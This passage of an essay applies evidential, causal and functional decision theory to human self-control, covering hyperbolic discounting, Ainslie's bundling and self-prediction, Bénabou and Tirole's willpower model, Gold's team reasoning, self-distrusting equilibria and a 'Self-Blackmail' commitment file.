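But *r* has to be the probability given everything he already knows, and this may be much lower than it first appears. Defenders of EDT make a similar point about the smoking lesion, known as the tickle defence. If the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them an urge, then a smoker who feels the urge already has evidence of the lesion, and lighting a cigarette gives him no more. The man outside the pizza shop can feel his craving too. If the craving is all that connects his choices on different days, giving in tells him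 nothing more about tomorrow. Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, doubts that rational people must know their own desires so well. If he is right, the choice may still be informative, especially to people who know little about their own desires.

Memory can remove evidence in the same way. Schwarz imagines someone who takes a pill that stops him forming memories for a few minutes, then faces a small version of Newcomb's problem with $10 in the transparent box. The experimenter explains that he faced the same choice yesterday, also under the pill, and that the opaque box now holds $1,000 only if he left the $10 behind. The money goes to charity. Yesterday's choice serves as the prediction, and a follower of EDT leaves the $10 if *r* is above 0.505. Without the pill, he would remember yesterday's choice, so today's choice would give him no evidence about it. Likewise, if a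 person remembers which snacks he ate, today's choice can give him evidence only about his future choices.

A follower of FDT cares why the slices agree. If they share a sweet tooth but reason separately, he treats the similarity as he would treat the lesion, and eats. He abstains if the same reasoning is likely enough to determine both choices. Suppose the other slice has a probability *s* of running the same decision procedure as he does on the same question, and otherwise tosses a coin. Then *r* is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, and he abstains if *s* exceeds 0.25, since *r* then exceeds 0.625. It is harder to say whether he ever faces the same question on two days, since today he remembers things that he did not know yesterday.

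### Objections from Mowshowitz's readers

Several readers doubted that days are alike enough. One pointed out that people sometimes refuse junk food because they have been eating it all week, so each decision depends on a recent history that no other day shares. Someone who compensates in this way may even be more likely to eat the snack tomorrow if they refuse it today, in which case abstaining has no advantage in the two-day game.

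However, a rule can take recent history into account. The same reader conceded that it would be very useful to follow the rule of not indulging when one has not indulged lately. Mowshowitz's rules worked somewhat like this, since what he could eat depended on his latest weight. The days also don't have to match perfectly, because a one-in-four chance of a copy is enough with these payoffs. The reader who took up flossing thought it especially suitable because the situation hardly varied. Every night after dinner, he was tired and wanted to do something else.

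Allowing for circumstances makes the rule easier to evade, because the person applying it must decide which circumstances count, and hungry people easily convince themselves that today is an exception. Dieters also eat much of their food without making any conscious decision. A choice made on reflection is good evidence of what people will do on other occasions when they reflect, but much weaker evidence of whether they will eat from a bag of crisps without thinking. The pizza shop was a favourable case because it was a single place on his regular route, and he had to stop and pay there.

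Another reader thought the theory was unnecessary, because someone who overeats every day can recognize this as a strategy and compare it with others without TDT. One man calculated that eating a 180-calorie doughnut from his office cafeteria every working day could add 13 pounds in a year. Mowshowitz's history partly supports the objection, since he changed his habits before he knew of the theory. Someone whose preferences stay the same from day to day may need only arithmetic like the doughnut calculation.

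Choosing between strategies instead of acts is not enough for a hyperbolic discounter. One of his strategies is to eat today and abstain from tomorrow onwards, and today he likes that one best. In the two-day game it is worth 1 to him, while abstaining on both days is worth 0. In *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, the collection that Pettigrew reviewed, Bermúdez reports Johanna Thoma's more general point that agents will usually prefer strategies that make selective exceptions for temptation to strategies that do not. The discounter is therefore still tempted, but now by a strategy instead of an act. He needs a reason to think that the exception is not really available. He has one if tomorrow's slice will look at the same list of strategies and reason in the same way, because it will then make an exception for itself too.

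The most damaging objection concerns the question Mowshowitz asked outside the shop. He asked what he would have today if he had never eaten knots, rather than what he would gain by next year if he stopped. One reader noticed that he had moved the comparison into the past. This made a remote benefit concrete, and the reader was almost certain that the concreteness explained the question's entire effect. Psychologists do recommend something similar. Bermúdez mentions picturing a long-term gain in a "hot", emotionally charged way as one technique for resisting temptation, and under Newall and Peacey's model of discounting we would also expect it to help.

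The evidence on imagination is mixed. Pettigrew reports that the psychologists Leonard Green and Joel Myerson studied a person who was unable to imagine the future, and that their results count against the idea that ease of imagining determines how steeply people discount. But this too is evidence from one person, and it concerns how people discount in general, not whether a vivid picture can help a particular dieter. A better reply is that the two explanations are compatible. Refusing one bag of knots does not make anyone thin, so a man who pictures himself thin as the reward for refusing it is deceiving himself unless he has reason to regard the refusal as one of hundreds. The likeness between his days gives him that reason, so it may have made the picture believable even if the picture supplied the motive. To test the two explanations separately, a researcher could ask some dieters to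 imagine the benefit as already present and others to treat today's choice as the choice they will always make.

### Refusing today as evidence about tomorrow

The philosopher Arif Ahmed reaches a similar conclusion from EDT in *Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2018), a chapter in the same collection. Pettigrew presents the argument with the example of someone who watches an episode of a television series during a coffee break and is tempted to watch another. She expects to face the same temptation at every coffee break for the rest of her working life. She would like to watch a second episode today but stop after one at every later break, because she feels the temptation only when it is in front of her. If stopping today made it likely enough that she would stop in future, she would prefer to stop.

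Ahmed does not think that stopping today will probably have so large an effect. He thinks it is evidence that she will stop next time, which is enough for a follower of EDT. Suppose she now values the second episode at 5 and stopping on each later occasion at 0.5. With 100 coffee breaks ahead of her, she should stop if doing so raises the probability of stopping on each of them by more than 0.1. A follower of CDT does the same calculation but counts only the part of the increase that she would cause, so she probably watches the second episode.

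Pettigrew observes that one could start from EDT and conclude that reason requires her to resist the snack, or start from the conviction that reason requires her to resist and conclude that EDT is true. The second argument is less convincing when FDT is among the alternatives, since followers of FDT may resist as well.

Ahmed's account has the advantage of not requiring anyone to decide whether a person runs the same computation on two days. A shared mood, an old habit or a stable character can link the days as well as shared reasoning can, and a person can check her own record to see how often one refusal has followed another. That record would have helped Mowshowitz little on his first day, when it contained almost nothing but purchases. But he had a line of reasoning that would be just as sound the next afternoon. A follower of EDT could also treat that reasoning as good news about the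 future, but TDT explains that it was relevant because he was settling what it would lead to whenever he went through it. Unlike Ahmed's account, TDT also gives him a reason to disregard a mere symptom.

Ahmed (2018) argues in a companion paper, *Rationality and Future Discounting*, that something is wrong with hyperbolic preferences themselves. His character Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, so she gives up 20 on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday. By Tuesday she values a unit on Thursday at only 0.2 of a unit on Wednesday, so she gives up 40 on Thursday to get back 10 on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 on each day, and foreseeing the second offer would not have prevented the loss. If she could discount at a constant rate, she would be safe from such trades and would need no theory to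 protect her from her own choices. One of Mowshowitz's readers suggested this remedy, though few people can change how they discount by deciding to.

### The person over time as the agent

The abstract of the philosopher Natalie Gold's *Team reasoning, framing, and self-control* (2013) contrasts "what should I-now do?" with "What should I, the person over time do?" Gold borrows the idea from a theory of cooperation in groups, in which a player who reasons as a member of a team works out which combination of actions would be best for the team and then does her own part. In Gold's version, the team is a person and the members are that person's time-slices, so each slice can ask the second question instead of the first.

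Gold's *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory* describes Jo, who has two days to prepare for an exam. Studying on either day makes her feel 3 units worse that day and 5 units better on the day of the exam. Each slice cares about the others but gives its own experience double weight. If both slices study, each gets 1, and if both rest, each gets 0. If only one studies, it gets −1 and the other gets 2. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, and slices that reason separately both rest. A follower of FDT would study only if *r* were above 0.75.

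A slice that reasons for Jo as a whole drops the double weight and adds up the experience of all the slices. A day's study then subtracts 3 from the total and adds 5, so the slice studies whatever the other slice does. Likewise, in the snack game, abstaining raises the sum of the two payoffs by 3 in either column. Gold is not satisfied with this result, because people seldom start on a plan unless they expect to carry it through, and because there would be no need to speak of a team if simple concern for all one's slices were enough.

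She therefore changes the exam to one that Jo passes only if she studies on both days. The total is then 4 if both slices study, −3 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Let *p* be the probability that the second slice will also identify with the person over time and do its part. The first slice should study when

4*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0, that is, when *p* > 3/7, or about 0.43.

Gold thinks many temptations look like this to the people who face them. A dieter wants to lose a kilo or fit into a dress, but skipping one dessert makes no noticeable difference, so there is no point in skipping the first unless she will skip enough of the others.

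Jo's first slice uses the probability *p* to forecast whether a teammate will turn up, and a follower of CDT could use it in the same way once she had adopted the team's aims. A follower of TDT keeps the slice's own biased preferences and uses the probability *r* to work out what else depends on her choice. Gold can account for resistance to a temptation that comes only once because the slices in Gold's account adopt the team's aims. Under FDT, the woman in the first section had no reason to leave the sofa on Wednesday if nothing else depended on her choice. But if she takes the standpoint of the person over time, she no longer discounts the benefit of exercise for the delay, and she values exercise at 100 and resting at 50.

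Team reasoning also explains how resolutions can help. *Guard against temptation* (Gold 2021) describes a resolution as a plan that an early slice makes for the team and stores in memory. A later slice that identifies with the person can recall its part without repeating the calculation, and remembering the plan may itself encourage it to identify with the person. Someone who reconsiders at the counter may still resist, because she may reconsider as the whole person. Gold cites studies in which people who felt more connected to their future selves were more patient, and in which weakening that feeling made people less patient. On her account, someone may resist on Monday and give in on Tuesday because she identified with her later selves only on Monday. TDT has no obvious explanation for this if she faced the same decision on both days.

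Gold has to explain why a slice should join the team. Thoma presents this as a dilemma. If the slices are separate agents, rationality cannot require one of them to make sacrifices for a team it never agreed to join. If they are all one person, her latest preferences might replace the earlier ones. Pettigrew suggests a middle position where the slices are like members of an activist group who take turns running it. Whoever is in charge may give some extra weight to her own wishes but must also count everyone else's. Gold adopts the comparison and adds that slices can be separate from one another and still be parts of the same person.

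She concedes that this does not show that a slice ought to identify with the person. Reasoning about means has to start from some ends, and those depend on whose standpoint one has already taken. An argument from the benefits of a larger standpoint could also support identifying with her family or with humanity. Gold looks outside decision theory for an answer, for example to the idea that people need to see themselves as lasting agents because their projects take years. TDT and Ahmed's account avoid this problem by leaving the slice's preferences unchanged, but both depend on other choices like the present one. Under either account, a dieter on holiday who is offered a dish he will never see again has grounds to refuse it only if he counts it as one more snack.

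## The drinker, the late-night worker and trust in later selves

A man who has been sober for some months wants a drink on a Saturday night. He would most like to drink tonight and stay sober from tomorrow, which would give him one more pleasant evening and nearly all the benefits of sobriety. But he has made that plan before, and each time he drank again the following weekend. One evening's drinking will do his health little harm, but it will give him a reason to doubt that he will be sober next year, and the prospect of a sober year was his main reason for refusing drinks.

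Another man works late every night because he doubts that he would make good use of tomorrow if he went to bed early. He has no craving to resist, and he will want the same thing in the morning as he wants tonight, but he does not trust his later selves either.

### The forecast as the stake

In *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, Ainslie (2009) argues that people resist temptation largely by predicting their own behavior. He calls this process recursive because the prediction affects the choice. When a dieter expects to resist a tempting dish, the benefits of the diet seem more likely, so she has more to lose by eating and resisting becomes easier. If she then thinks of a loophole, and suspects that she might use it and later decide she had cheated, her confidence falls and she has less to lose. When the options are nearly balanced, a small change in the prediction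 can tip the choice. Ainslie concludes that nobody, including the dieter, can predict such a choice from her incentives alone.

Like the reader who compared two days of snacking to a prisoner's dilemma, Ainslie sees successive selves as players in a repeated game. Unlike the victim of a betrayal in a game between two people, tomorrow's self has no way to punish tonight's self for drinking, and no wish to. But if tonight's self drinks, tomorrow's self drinks too, because lasting sobriety no longer seems likely and abstaining therefore looks like wasted effort. Expecting this deters tonight's self much as a threat of revenge would.

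Some lapses are more discouraging than others. *On Defecting On Yourself*, an online essay that retells Ainslie's example, points out that a man who drinks early in January has wasted the fresh start of a new year and can hardly expect to stop on an ordinary Tuesday. The essay concludes that his only stable courses are never drinking and always drinking. This overlooks rules with exceptions. For instance, he might decide that drinking on New Year's Eve is no evidence of how he will act during the rest of the year.

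Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, replies that the man could then say the same about his birthday, other people's birthdays and Saturdays. A rule is easier to defend if it follows an obvious line, such as the one between some alcohol and none. Ainslie uses this to explain why most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit, while only about 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep their weight down in the long term. Dieters have no such line because they have to eat something. But eating differs from smoking in many other ways, so these figures alone cannot show that the missing line is why most dieters fail.

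Ainslie has a similar explanation for why groups such as Alcoholics Anonymous ask members to admit they are helpless against their addiction. If a member believes that one drink always leads to loss of control, each drink puts her whole sobriety at risk, so she cannot bargain with herself over small exceptions. But the belief can do harm if she slips. Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, describe the "abstinence violation effect", in which a small lapse turns into a full relapse because the person feels bad and loses confidence.

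### Adding up future evenings

Suppose the drinker discounts hyperbolically, with k = 1 per day. A drink is worth 5 to him tonight, and staying sober is worth 9 tomorrow, when he wakes up well.

Drinking: 5/1 = 5

Abstaining: 9/2 = 4.5

He drinks. But suppose he will face the same choice again in five days and in ten days, and tonight's decision settles all three.

Drinking: 5/1 + 5/6 + 5/11 = 6.29

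Abstaining: 9/2 + 9/7 + 9/12 = 6.54

Now he abstains, although he discounts each reward as before. Only tonight's drink is close enough that he values it more than the morning after it. Tonight, he prefers the two later mornings to the two later drinks. Ainslie calls adding up similar choices in this way "bundling".

Bundling makes no difference to someone who discounts at a constant rate. If the man halved the value of a reward for each day of delay, he would also value tonight's drink at 5 and tomorrow morning at 4.5, but he would value three drinks at 5.16 and three mornings at 4.65. Both values in each later pair shrink by the same factor, so adding pairs cannot reverse his preference.

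In real life, nothing forces the drinker to repeat tonight's choice. Let *p* be the probability that he abstains on each later occasion if he abstains tonight, and *q* the probability if he drinks tonight. Abstaining tonight costs him 0.5. Abstaining on the two later occasions is worth 0.45 and 0.30 more to him than drinking on them, or 0.75 in all. He should therefore abstain tonight when

0.75 × (*p* − *q*) > 0.5, that is, when *p* − *q* > 0.67.

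With ten occasions, five days apart, the difference has to exceed only 0.30, because he has more to lose.

Suppose he would give up trying if he drank tonight, so *q* is 0. With three occasions, he abstains if he puts *p* at 0.8, and his success supports his confidence. If he puts *p* at 0.5, he drinks, and this confirms his doubts. Two men with the same tastes and impatience can therefore behave differently on the same Saturday because one trusts himself more.

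Ainslie illustrates the role of the forecast with a thought experiment about a smoker trying to quit. An angel tells her that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day whatever she does now, so refusing the cigarette she craves seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. In both cases *p* and *q* are equal. Ainslie infers that a cigarette ordinarily matters as a precedent, and that its physical effects on later choices cannot explain why she refuses it.

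This inference goes too far. Smoking a cigarette today might set a bad precedent, but it might also revive her craving and make tomorrow's cigarette harder to refuse. The angel's news rules out both effects. The story therefore suggests that she cares how today's choice is connected with later ones, but the story doesn't show what connects them.

### Experiments on bundled choices

The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested bundling on students in 2001. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes the experiment. Kirby and Guastello first used auctions to find two sums of money for which a student preferred the smaller today to the larger in six days, but preferred the larger in 16 days to the smaller in ten. They then offered the choice between the smaller sum today and the larger in six days again, and explained that it would recur every ten days,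 making five choices in all.

| What the students heard | Share who switched to the larger, later sum |
|---|---|
| They could choose freely each time | 33% |
| They could choose freely, but today's choice was the best indication of the later ones | 46% |
| Today's choice would apply all five times | 84% |

The second group is most like the drinker, but its result is the least certain. The difference between 33 and 46 per cent was not statistically significant. *Choice bundling, unpacked* (Stein and Madden, 2021) notes that the same suggestion did have a significant effect when the reward was food. According to Ainslie, the auctions found the smallest immediate sum that each student strictly preferred, so the students were close to indifferent from the start. A slight influence could have changed their minds, and some might have switched just because they were answering a close question a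 second time.

*Building blocks of self-control* (Ainslie and Monterosso, 2003) reports a test for the same effect in eight rats. One lever delivered between 25 and 150 microlitres of sugar water at once, and another always delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. In half of the 72 sessions a press delivered the chosen drink once, and in the other half it delivered the drink three times, in six-second cycles. The rats waited for the larger drink more often when each press delivered three drinks. The difference was clearest when the immediate drink was between 50 and 100 microlitres, since outside that range the rats nearly always preferred the same lever. The rats presumably had no resolutions and no wish to please the experimenters, so the result supports Ainslie's view that bundling works through the discount curve itself.

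In experiments with people, the size of a bundle might explain some of the added patience, because people discount large sums less steeply than small ones and five payments add up to more than one. Stein and Madden therefore kept the totals constant. They asked 252 adults to choose between imaginary payments totalling $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, paid as a lump sum or in three or nine instalments. On average, participants were indifferent between the two when the delay was 266 days for a lump sum, 443 days for three instalments and 715 days for nine. Adding up hyperbolically discounted values predicted these averages well, but individuals varied too much for Stein and Madden to conclude that the predictions and results were equivalent.

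*Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, counts four bundling experiments with people, three of which succeeded. One was by Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues, who offered students a choice between sums of money every two weeks. The students who smoked became more patient both when their first choice was binding and when the experimenters merely suggested that it predicted the others, but the non-smokers did not. Bundling may also do more to make people avoid harm than seek benefits. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* reports this for cigarette smokers, which is encouraging for a drinker who hopes mainly to avoid losing his health or job.

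In most of this work, the experimenter tied the choices together. The results are good evidence that people and rats add up delayed rewards in roughly the way Ainslie supposes, but much weaker evidence that a person can tie his own choices together just by treating one as a test case for the rest. People might take even the suggestion that today's choice predicts later ones as a hint about which choice the experimenter approves of. A better test would record what people expect of themselves before and after each choice, and check whether those whose expectations change most are also the most patient.

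Wang and Monterosso describe an indirect test in which two people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players who had been cooperating cooperated less for many rounds after a false report that the other had defected. A false report of cooperation affected players who had been defecting only in the next round. Trust was easier to destroy than to restore, which resembles what happens after a lapse. But these players could retaliate against each other, whereas Ainslie's later selves only become discouraged.

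Ainslie also mentions Orthodox Jews who smoke on other days but never on the Sabbath, and who report that abstaining takes little effort. This is surprising if willpower is a fuel that resisting temptation uses up, but it makes sense if resisting is easier for people who are sure they will succeed. However, these smokers also have a religious reason to abstain and live among people who expect them to.

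### Judging one's will by what one did

Bénabou and Tirole think Ainslie does not clearly explain why misbehaving today should make misbehaving tomorrow more likely. They suggest that people forget their motives more readily than their actions. A man who craves a drink discovers how strong his will is, but he cannot later recall exactly how the craving felt. He remembers whether he drank, so he judges his willpower by his conduct, much as he would judge someone else's. Bénabou and Tirole cite studies of painful medical procedures in which patients' memories of the pain differed systematically from their reports at the time.

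The model covers two days. Each morning the man decides whether to try to abstain. If he tries, he meets the craving in the afternoon and either holds out or gives in. Suppose that not trying is worth 2, trying and giving in is worth 4, and holding out is worth 10 minus 3 for the discomfort. In the morning, the immediate 2 from not trying feels like 5. In the afternoon, the discomfort feels like 4 if he is strong-willed and like 7.5 if he is weak-willed. Holding out brings him 10 instead of 4, a gain of 6, so only a strong-willed man would hold out if nothing else were at stake.

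That is the position on the second afternoon. On the second morning, the man does not know which type he is. If *w* is the probability he assigns to being strong-willed, he tries when

7*w* + 4(1 − *w*) > 5, that is, when *w* > 1/3.

On the first afternoon, the weak-willed man has an extra reason to hold out. If he gives in and remembers it, tomorrow he will know that he is weak-willed, so he will not try and will get 2 instead of 4. If he values tomorrow at 0.9 of today, avoiding this loss is worth 1.8 to him now. Holding out is then worth 7.8 in total, which exceeds the discomfort that feels like 7.5, so he holds out, provided that he began with *w* above one third. If he would remember a lapse only with probability *m*, the extra reason shrinks to 1.8*m*, and he holds out only when *m* is above 0.83. This could explain why people who keep a written record of their lapses tend to have fewer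 of them.

In the same model, if someone else forces the man to abstain on the first day, he learns nothing about his will from abstaining. Bénabou and Tirole find that such control helps people with very little confidence in themselves, makes no difference to those with a lot, and can harm those in between, who might have gained enough confidence to try again on their own. Precommitment may have the same drawback, since it can keep a person from finding out whether he needed it.

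Personal rules can also become too strict. Suppose that on one day in five the man is ill, and holding out would cause him 6.5 of discomfort for a benefit of 6. He would do better to give in. But if tomorrow's self will treat any lapse as proof of a weak will, even a strong-willed man loses a lot by giving in. Trying tomorrow would be worth 6.4 to him on average, against 2 for not trying, and the difference is worth 3.96 today. The discomfort feels like 8.7, which is less than 6 plus 3.96, so he holds out even though the actual discomfort of 6.5 is greater than the benefit of 6.

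Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain misers, workaholics and people with anorexia, whose behavior they attribute to a fear of finding themselves weak rather than to caring too much about the future. They expect such compulsion mainly in people who have little confidence in themselves and cannot later check whether an excuse was genuine. They cite a study in which about a quarter of the participants chose a luxury such as a massage or a gourmet meal over a cash prize worth at least as much, explaining that they would have spent the cash on necessities such as rent. The study shows that some people expect to be too strict with themselves, but not that they are strict because they fear finding themselves weak.

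Ainslie objects to this kind of model's quasi-hyperbolic discount curve, which reduces the value of every delayed reward by one fixed proportion and then discounts at a constant rate. Bundling can work with such a curve. A man who halves the value of all delayed rewards and discounts no further values the three drinks at 10 and the three mornings at 13.5. But he already cares as much about next week as about tomorrow. Ainslie thinks people are born impatient and have to learn to care about the distant future, so a model that assumes this patience from the start leaves out much of what it should explain.

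### The worker who does not expect to use an early night

Bénabou and Tirole's drinker distrusts himself because he does not know how strong his will is. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes distrust that can last without this uncertainty. In its example, Dean thinks of himself as hard-working and would get more done if he slept properly, but he works late because he does not believe that tomorrow's self will work hard even after an early night. Another character, Charlie, works late because she would feel guilty about resting after a poor day. The late night spoils the next day, and she feels guilty again. Charlie could trust her later selves completely and still be stuck, because each self leaves the resting to another.

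*On Defecting On Yourself* treats working past the planned end of the day as a betrayal of an agreement between selves. Its narrator, who has tried both ways, reports getting more done when earlier and later selves can rely on each other. The essay recommends dividing work between selves the way countries divide production. A tired self gives up little useful work by sleeping, so it should sleep and leave the work to an alert self. This is good advice for Dean only if tomorrow's self does its share.

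The formal model represents an agent as a series of time-slices, each a function that takes the history so far and returns an act. All the slices want the same total reward and discount it at a constant rate, so their preferences never reverse. Each slice also assigns probabilities to the functions that will come after it. The agent is locally rational if no slice could expect to do better by changing only its own function.

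For example, suppose a late night's work is worth 1, an early night followed by a productive day is worth 2, and an idle day is worth 0. Each reward carries 0.9 times the weight of the one before it. Every slice works late as long as all the earlier ones did, but if any slice does something else, all its successors are idle.

Working late: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

Taking one early night: 2 + 0 + 0 + … = 2

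Every slice therefore works late. Each correctly predicts what its successors do and would do, and the agent is locally rational. Yet a series of early nights would be worth 20. Caring more about the future would not change the agent's choice, because it also gives the idleness more weight. Working late is the better choice for any discount factor above one half.

Dean may keep working late even if he sees only a small chance of collapse. If he were sure that he would return to late nights after one early night, taking it would be worth 2 + 9 = 11, and he would go to bed. If he thought the chance of becoming idle forever instead was more than 1/9, he would keep working late. If he were more hopeful and thought that one early night might lead to early nights forever, he would go to bed unless he put the chance of collapse above 5/9.

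### Whether later selves would carry out the threat

Dean's later selves probably would not be idle. If he goes to bed early tonight, tomorrow's self gains nothing by wasting the day. Even if it expects all its successors to be idle, it can get 2 for itself by working well. Game theorists call a threat credible only if carrying it out would be the best choice at the time.

If we require every slice to choose as well as it can after every possible history, the trap disappears. Let *v* be the lowest value that the future could have after any history. A slice can always take the 2 and leave its successor with a future worth at least *v*. Since no slice does worse than it could,

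*v* ≥ 2 + 0.9*v*, so *v* ≥ 20.

Because 20 is also the most the agent can get, every slice must choose the early night. This argument works only if all the slices want the same thing, so it does not apply to the drinker, whose later selves would prefer to drink when the time came.

Bénabou and Tirole saw a related weakness in modelling a person as playing a repeated game with himself. Such games have infinitely many equilibria, and after a lapse the remaining selves could agree to ignore it and start again. In their own model, a remembered lapse permanently changes the person's opinion of himself, so his later selves respond to what they now believe about him and not just to a broken agreement.

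De Font-Reaulx's 2025 model relies on repeated rounds. As *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes it, a day self makes commitments, and a night self keeps them to build a reputation. The model treats the night self as the same player in every round, although each round stands for a different day. Without this assumption, each night self would bear the burden of keeping its word while its successors got the benefit, so it would need some other reason to care about them.

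*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* does not treat the usual test of credibility as final. Vengeful people carry out punishments that bring them no benefit, and prisons and schools sometimes punish more than the consequences would justify. The post suggests that the threat of endless idleness would be credible if complete distrust of one's future selves were part of one's identity, meaning roughly one's model of oneself. A recovering alcoholic usually refuses a drink because she has come to think of herself as sober and drinking would throw that self-image into crisis, not because she has worked out how it would change her forecasts.

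The post compares such an identity to a Schelling fence, a conspicuous line that several parties can respect without negotiating over it. Slices that share an identity would not have to work out what each expects the others to expect, which would save a great deal of calculation. The post conjectures, without proving it, that some classes of locally rational agents can be described as following an identity of this kind. Its simplest example is a fixed routine. An identity can preserve bad patterns as well as good ones, as when Charlie stays up late partly because she sees herself as hard-working.

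Ainslie also counts thoughts like "I am not the kind of person who gets drunk" among the strongest commitments, but he attributes their strength to self-prediction, because a single lapse would damage them so much. It is hard to test this explanation by asking people, since he notes that they seldom report treating their choices as test cases. His story about the angel, in which a smoker knows that her future is fixed, might help. If being a non-smoker matters to her only as a forecast, she has no reason to refuse a cigarette. If she still refuses, her identity gives her a reason beyond the forecast.

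One reader of *On Defecting On Yourself* rejected the idea of bargaining selves. He regards himself as a single entity extended in time, and goes to the gym today because he decided to yesterday. He admits that this works only for someone who is already fairly coherent. His view is close to the standpoint of the person over time that Gold recommends and, like Gold's, doesn't explain how a divided person could come to adopt it.

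### Causes, signs and shared reasoning

None of these accounts needs a predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the man already knows how strong his will is when he feels the craving, so giving in would tell him nothing new. Giving in matters because he may remember it tomorrow and stop trying. That is an ordinary effect of his choice, and a follower of CDT would hold out for the same reason. In the worker's case, too, a slice works late because it expects that an early night would cause later slices to be idle.

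Ainslie's drinker knows less about himself, so in choosing to drink he may learn that his thirst is stronger than he thought. Part of the difference between *p* and *q* then comes from what drinking reveals, and part from what it causes, such as discouragement next week. Followers of each decision theory treat these two parts as they did in the daily snack case, and only followers of CDT always ignore what drinking reveals.

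FDT matters more in Dean's case. The test for local rationality changes one slice while holding the others fixed. If all the slices run the same decision procedure, a follower of FDT rejects this test, because a different output tonight would mean a different output on every later night. She compares a payoff of 10 for working late every night with 20 for going to bed early every night, and goes to bed early. She may instead be unsure whether her successors share her procedure, and expect those that don't to be idle after an early night. In that case, she goes to bed early if she thinks the chance that they share it is above 4/9.

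The theories also differ on what a drinker should do if he were certain to forget tonight completely and his body would fully recover. In Bénabou and Tirole's model he would have no reason to abstain, because tomorrow he could not count a forgotten drink as evidence against himself. On Ainslie's account he might still abstain, because drinking would lower his confidence while he was choosing tonight, even if it was restored by morning. A follower of FDT would ask whether the argument that permits this drink would be just as convincing next Saturday, when he would not remember having used it before.

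## A file of commitments that loses its power at the first failure

Writing commitments down gives a person more reason to keep them, because the record preserves every failure. A drinker who could forget his lapses would have less reason to avoid them. The blog post "Self-Blackmail" describes a file of commitments that its writer used to make herself do more work. She carried out every commitment in it, knowing that a single failure would permanently end the file's power to motivate her. The file lasted about half a year.

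The author is Jack LaSota, known as Ziz. According to a June 2026 Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal, LaSota faces Maryland charges of trespassing and illegal gun and drug possession, and a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive.

Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at MIRI, examined the technique in *Self-Blackmail and Alternatives* (2025). She accepts much of Ziz's own criticism of it, but thinks that a modest version can work and that people often have a better way to commit themselves.

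### Why one failure is enough

Suppose a woman has written in such a file that she will exercise tonight. Exercising feels 5 units worse than resting, but a working file is worth 20 units to her because of what it will get her to do later. She exercises because the file would stop working if she skipped.

Now suppose she skips and tries to use the file again next week. If it still worked, she would have lost nothing by skipping and would know that she could skip again, so the file would give her no reason to do anything. Believing that the file survives a failure therefore makes it stop working. If she believes instead that a failure destroys it, that belief comes true after she skips, because she then expects to ignore her entries and has no working file to protect by obeying them.

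She might still be tempted to start a second file and declare that the first did not count. The second file works only if she believes she will keep the commitments in it, and her failure to keep those in the first is evidence that she won't.

The file connects choices that have little in common. Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to weekly gym visits, where each decision is like the next, as with the daily snack. Their reasoning is much weaker when today's task is a run and tomorrow's is a tax return. The file puts both tasks on one record, so failing at one removes a reason to do the other. This is an ordinary causal effect that an agent following CDT can use.

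### What each new entry puts at risk

The file loses its power the first time its owner breaks a commitment in it. If she keeps each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, her chance of keeping all *n* commitments is *pⁿ*.

| Chance of keeping each commitment | 10 commitments | 25 commitments | 50 commitments | 100 commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
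| 99% | 90% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 98% | 82% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 95% | 60% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |

Someone who keeps 98 per cent of her commitments is unusually reliable, yet she has only a 36 per cent chance of keeping 50 in a row. If she wrote one every working day, she would have 130 after half a year. To have an even chance of keeping them all, she would need to keep each one with a probability of about 99.5 per cent.

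Real commitments are not independent. A bout of flu might break five at once, which does no more damage to the file than breaking one. Failures that cluster therefore make a long unbroken record somewhat more likely than the table suggests. Commitments that compete for the same hours make it less likely, because each new one makes the others harder to keep. Ziz's file failed this way when she put too much on it with too tight a deadline.

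If the owner has a 98 per cent chance of keeping each commitment, she can expect to complete 49 before her first failure, whether she writes them over a month or a year. At 99.5 per cent, she can expect to complete 199. She therefore gains more by choosing commitments she is nearly certain to keep than by writing them faster.

By the same arithmetic, if the file is worth 20 and a new entry would bring her *b*, she should add it only when *p* × *b* exceeds (1 − *p*) × 20. If she is 98 per cent sure of keeping the entry, it has to bring her only about 0.41, but if she is 80 per cent sure, it has to bring her more than 5. The more valuable the file is, the less she should risk it on difficult tasks, although those are the ones she most wants help with.

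Taylor uses a version of the technique that fits these figures. When using addictive substances such as nicotine, she has sometimes committed to recording how much she used, but not to using less. She doesn't find this hard to keep up, and it lets her notice changes. She calls this a "satisficer" use, meaning that she aims for a good enough result, and contrasts it with Ziz's "maximizer" use, in which Ziz tried to get as much work as possible out of the file.

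### When one part threatens another

Ziz wrote that the file split her into a commander, who made the hard decisions in advance, and a commanded part, who did the suffering. The commanded part took comfort in not having to choose, since it could do its assigned work and trust the plan. But the commander also threatened it with the loss of the file, which is why the post calls the technique blackmail. Followers of FDT are known for refusing blackmail, so the commanded part might seem to have a reason to disobey.

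Yudkowsky and Soares take the mechanical blackmail problem from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer has a secret that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once she starts the program, she cannot stop it herself, so she starts it only if she predicts the victim will pay.

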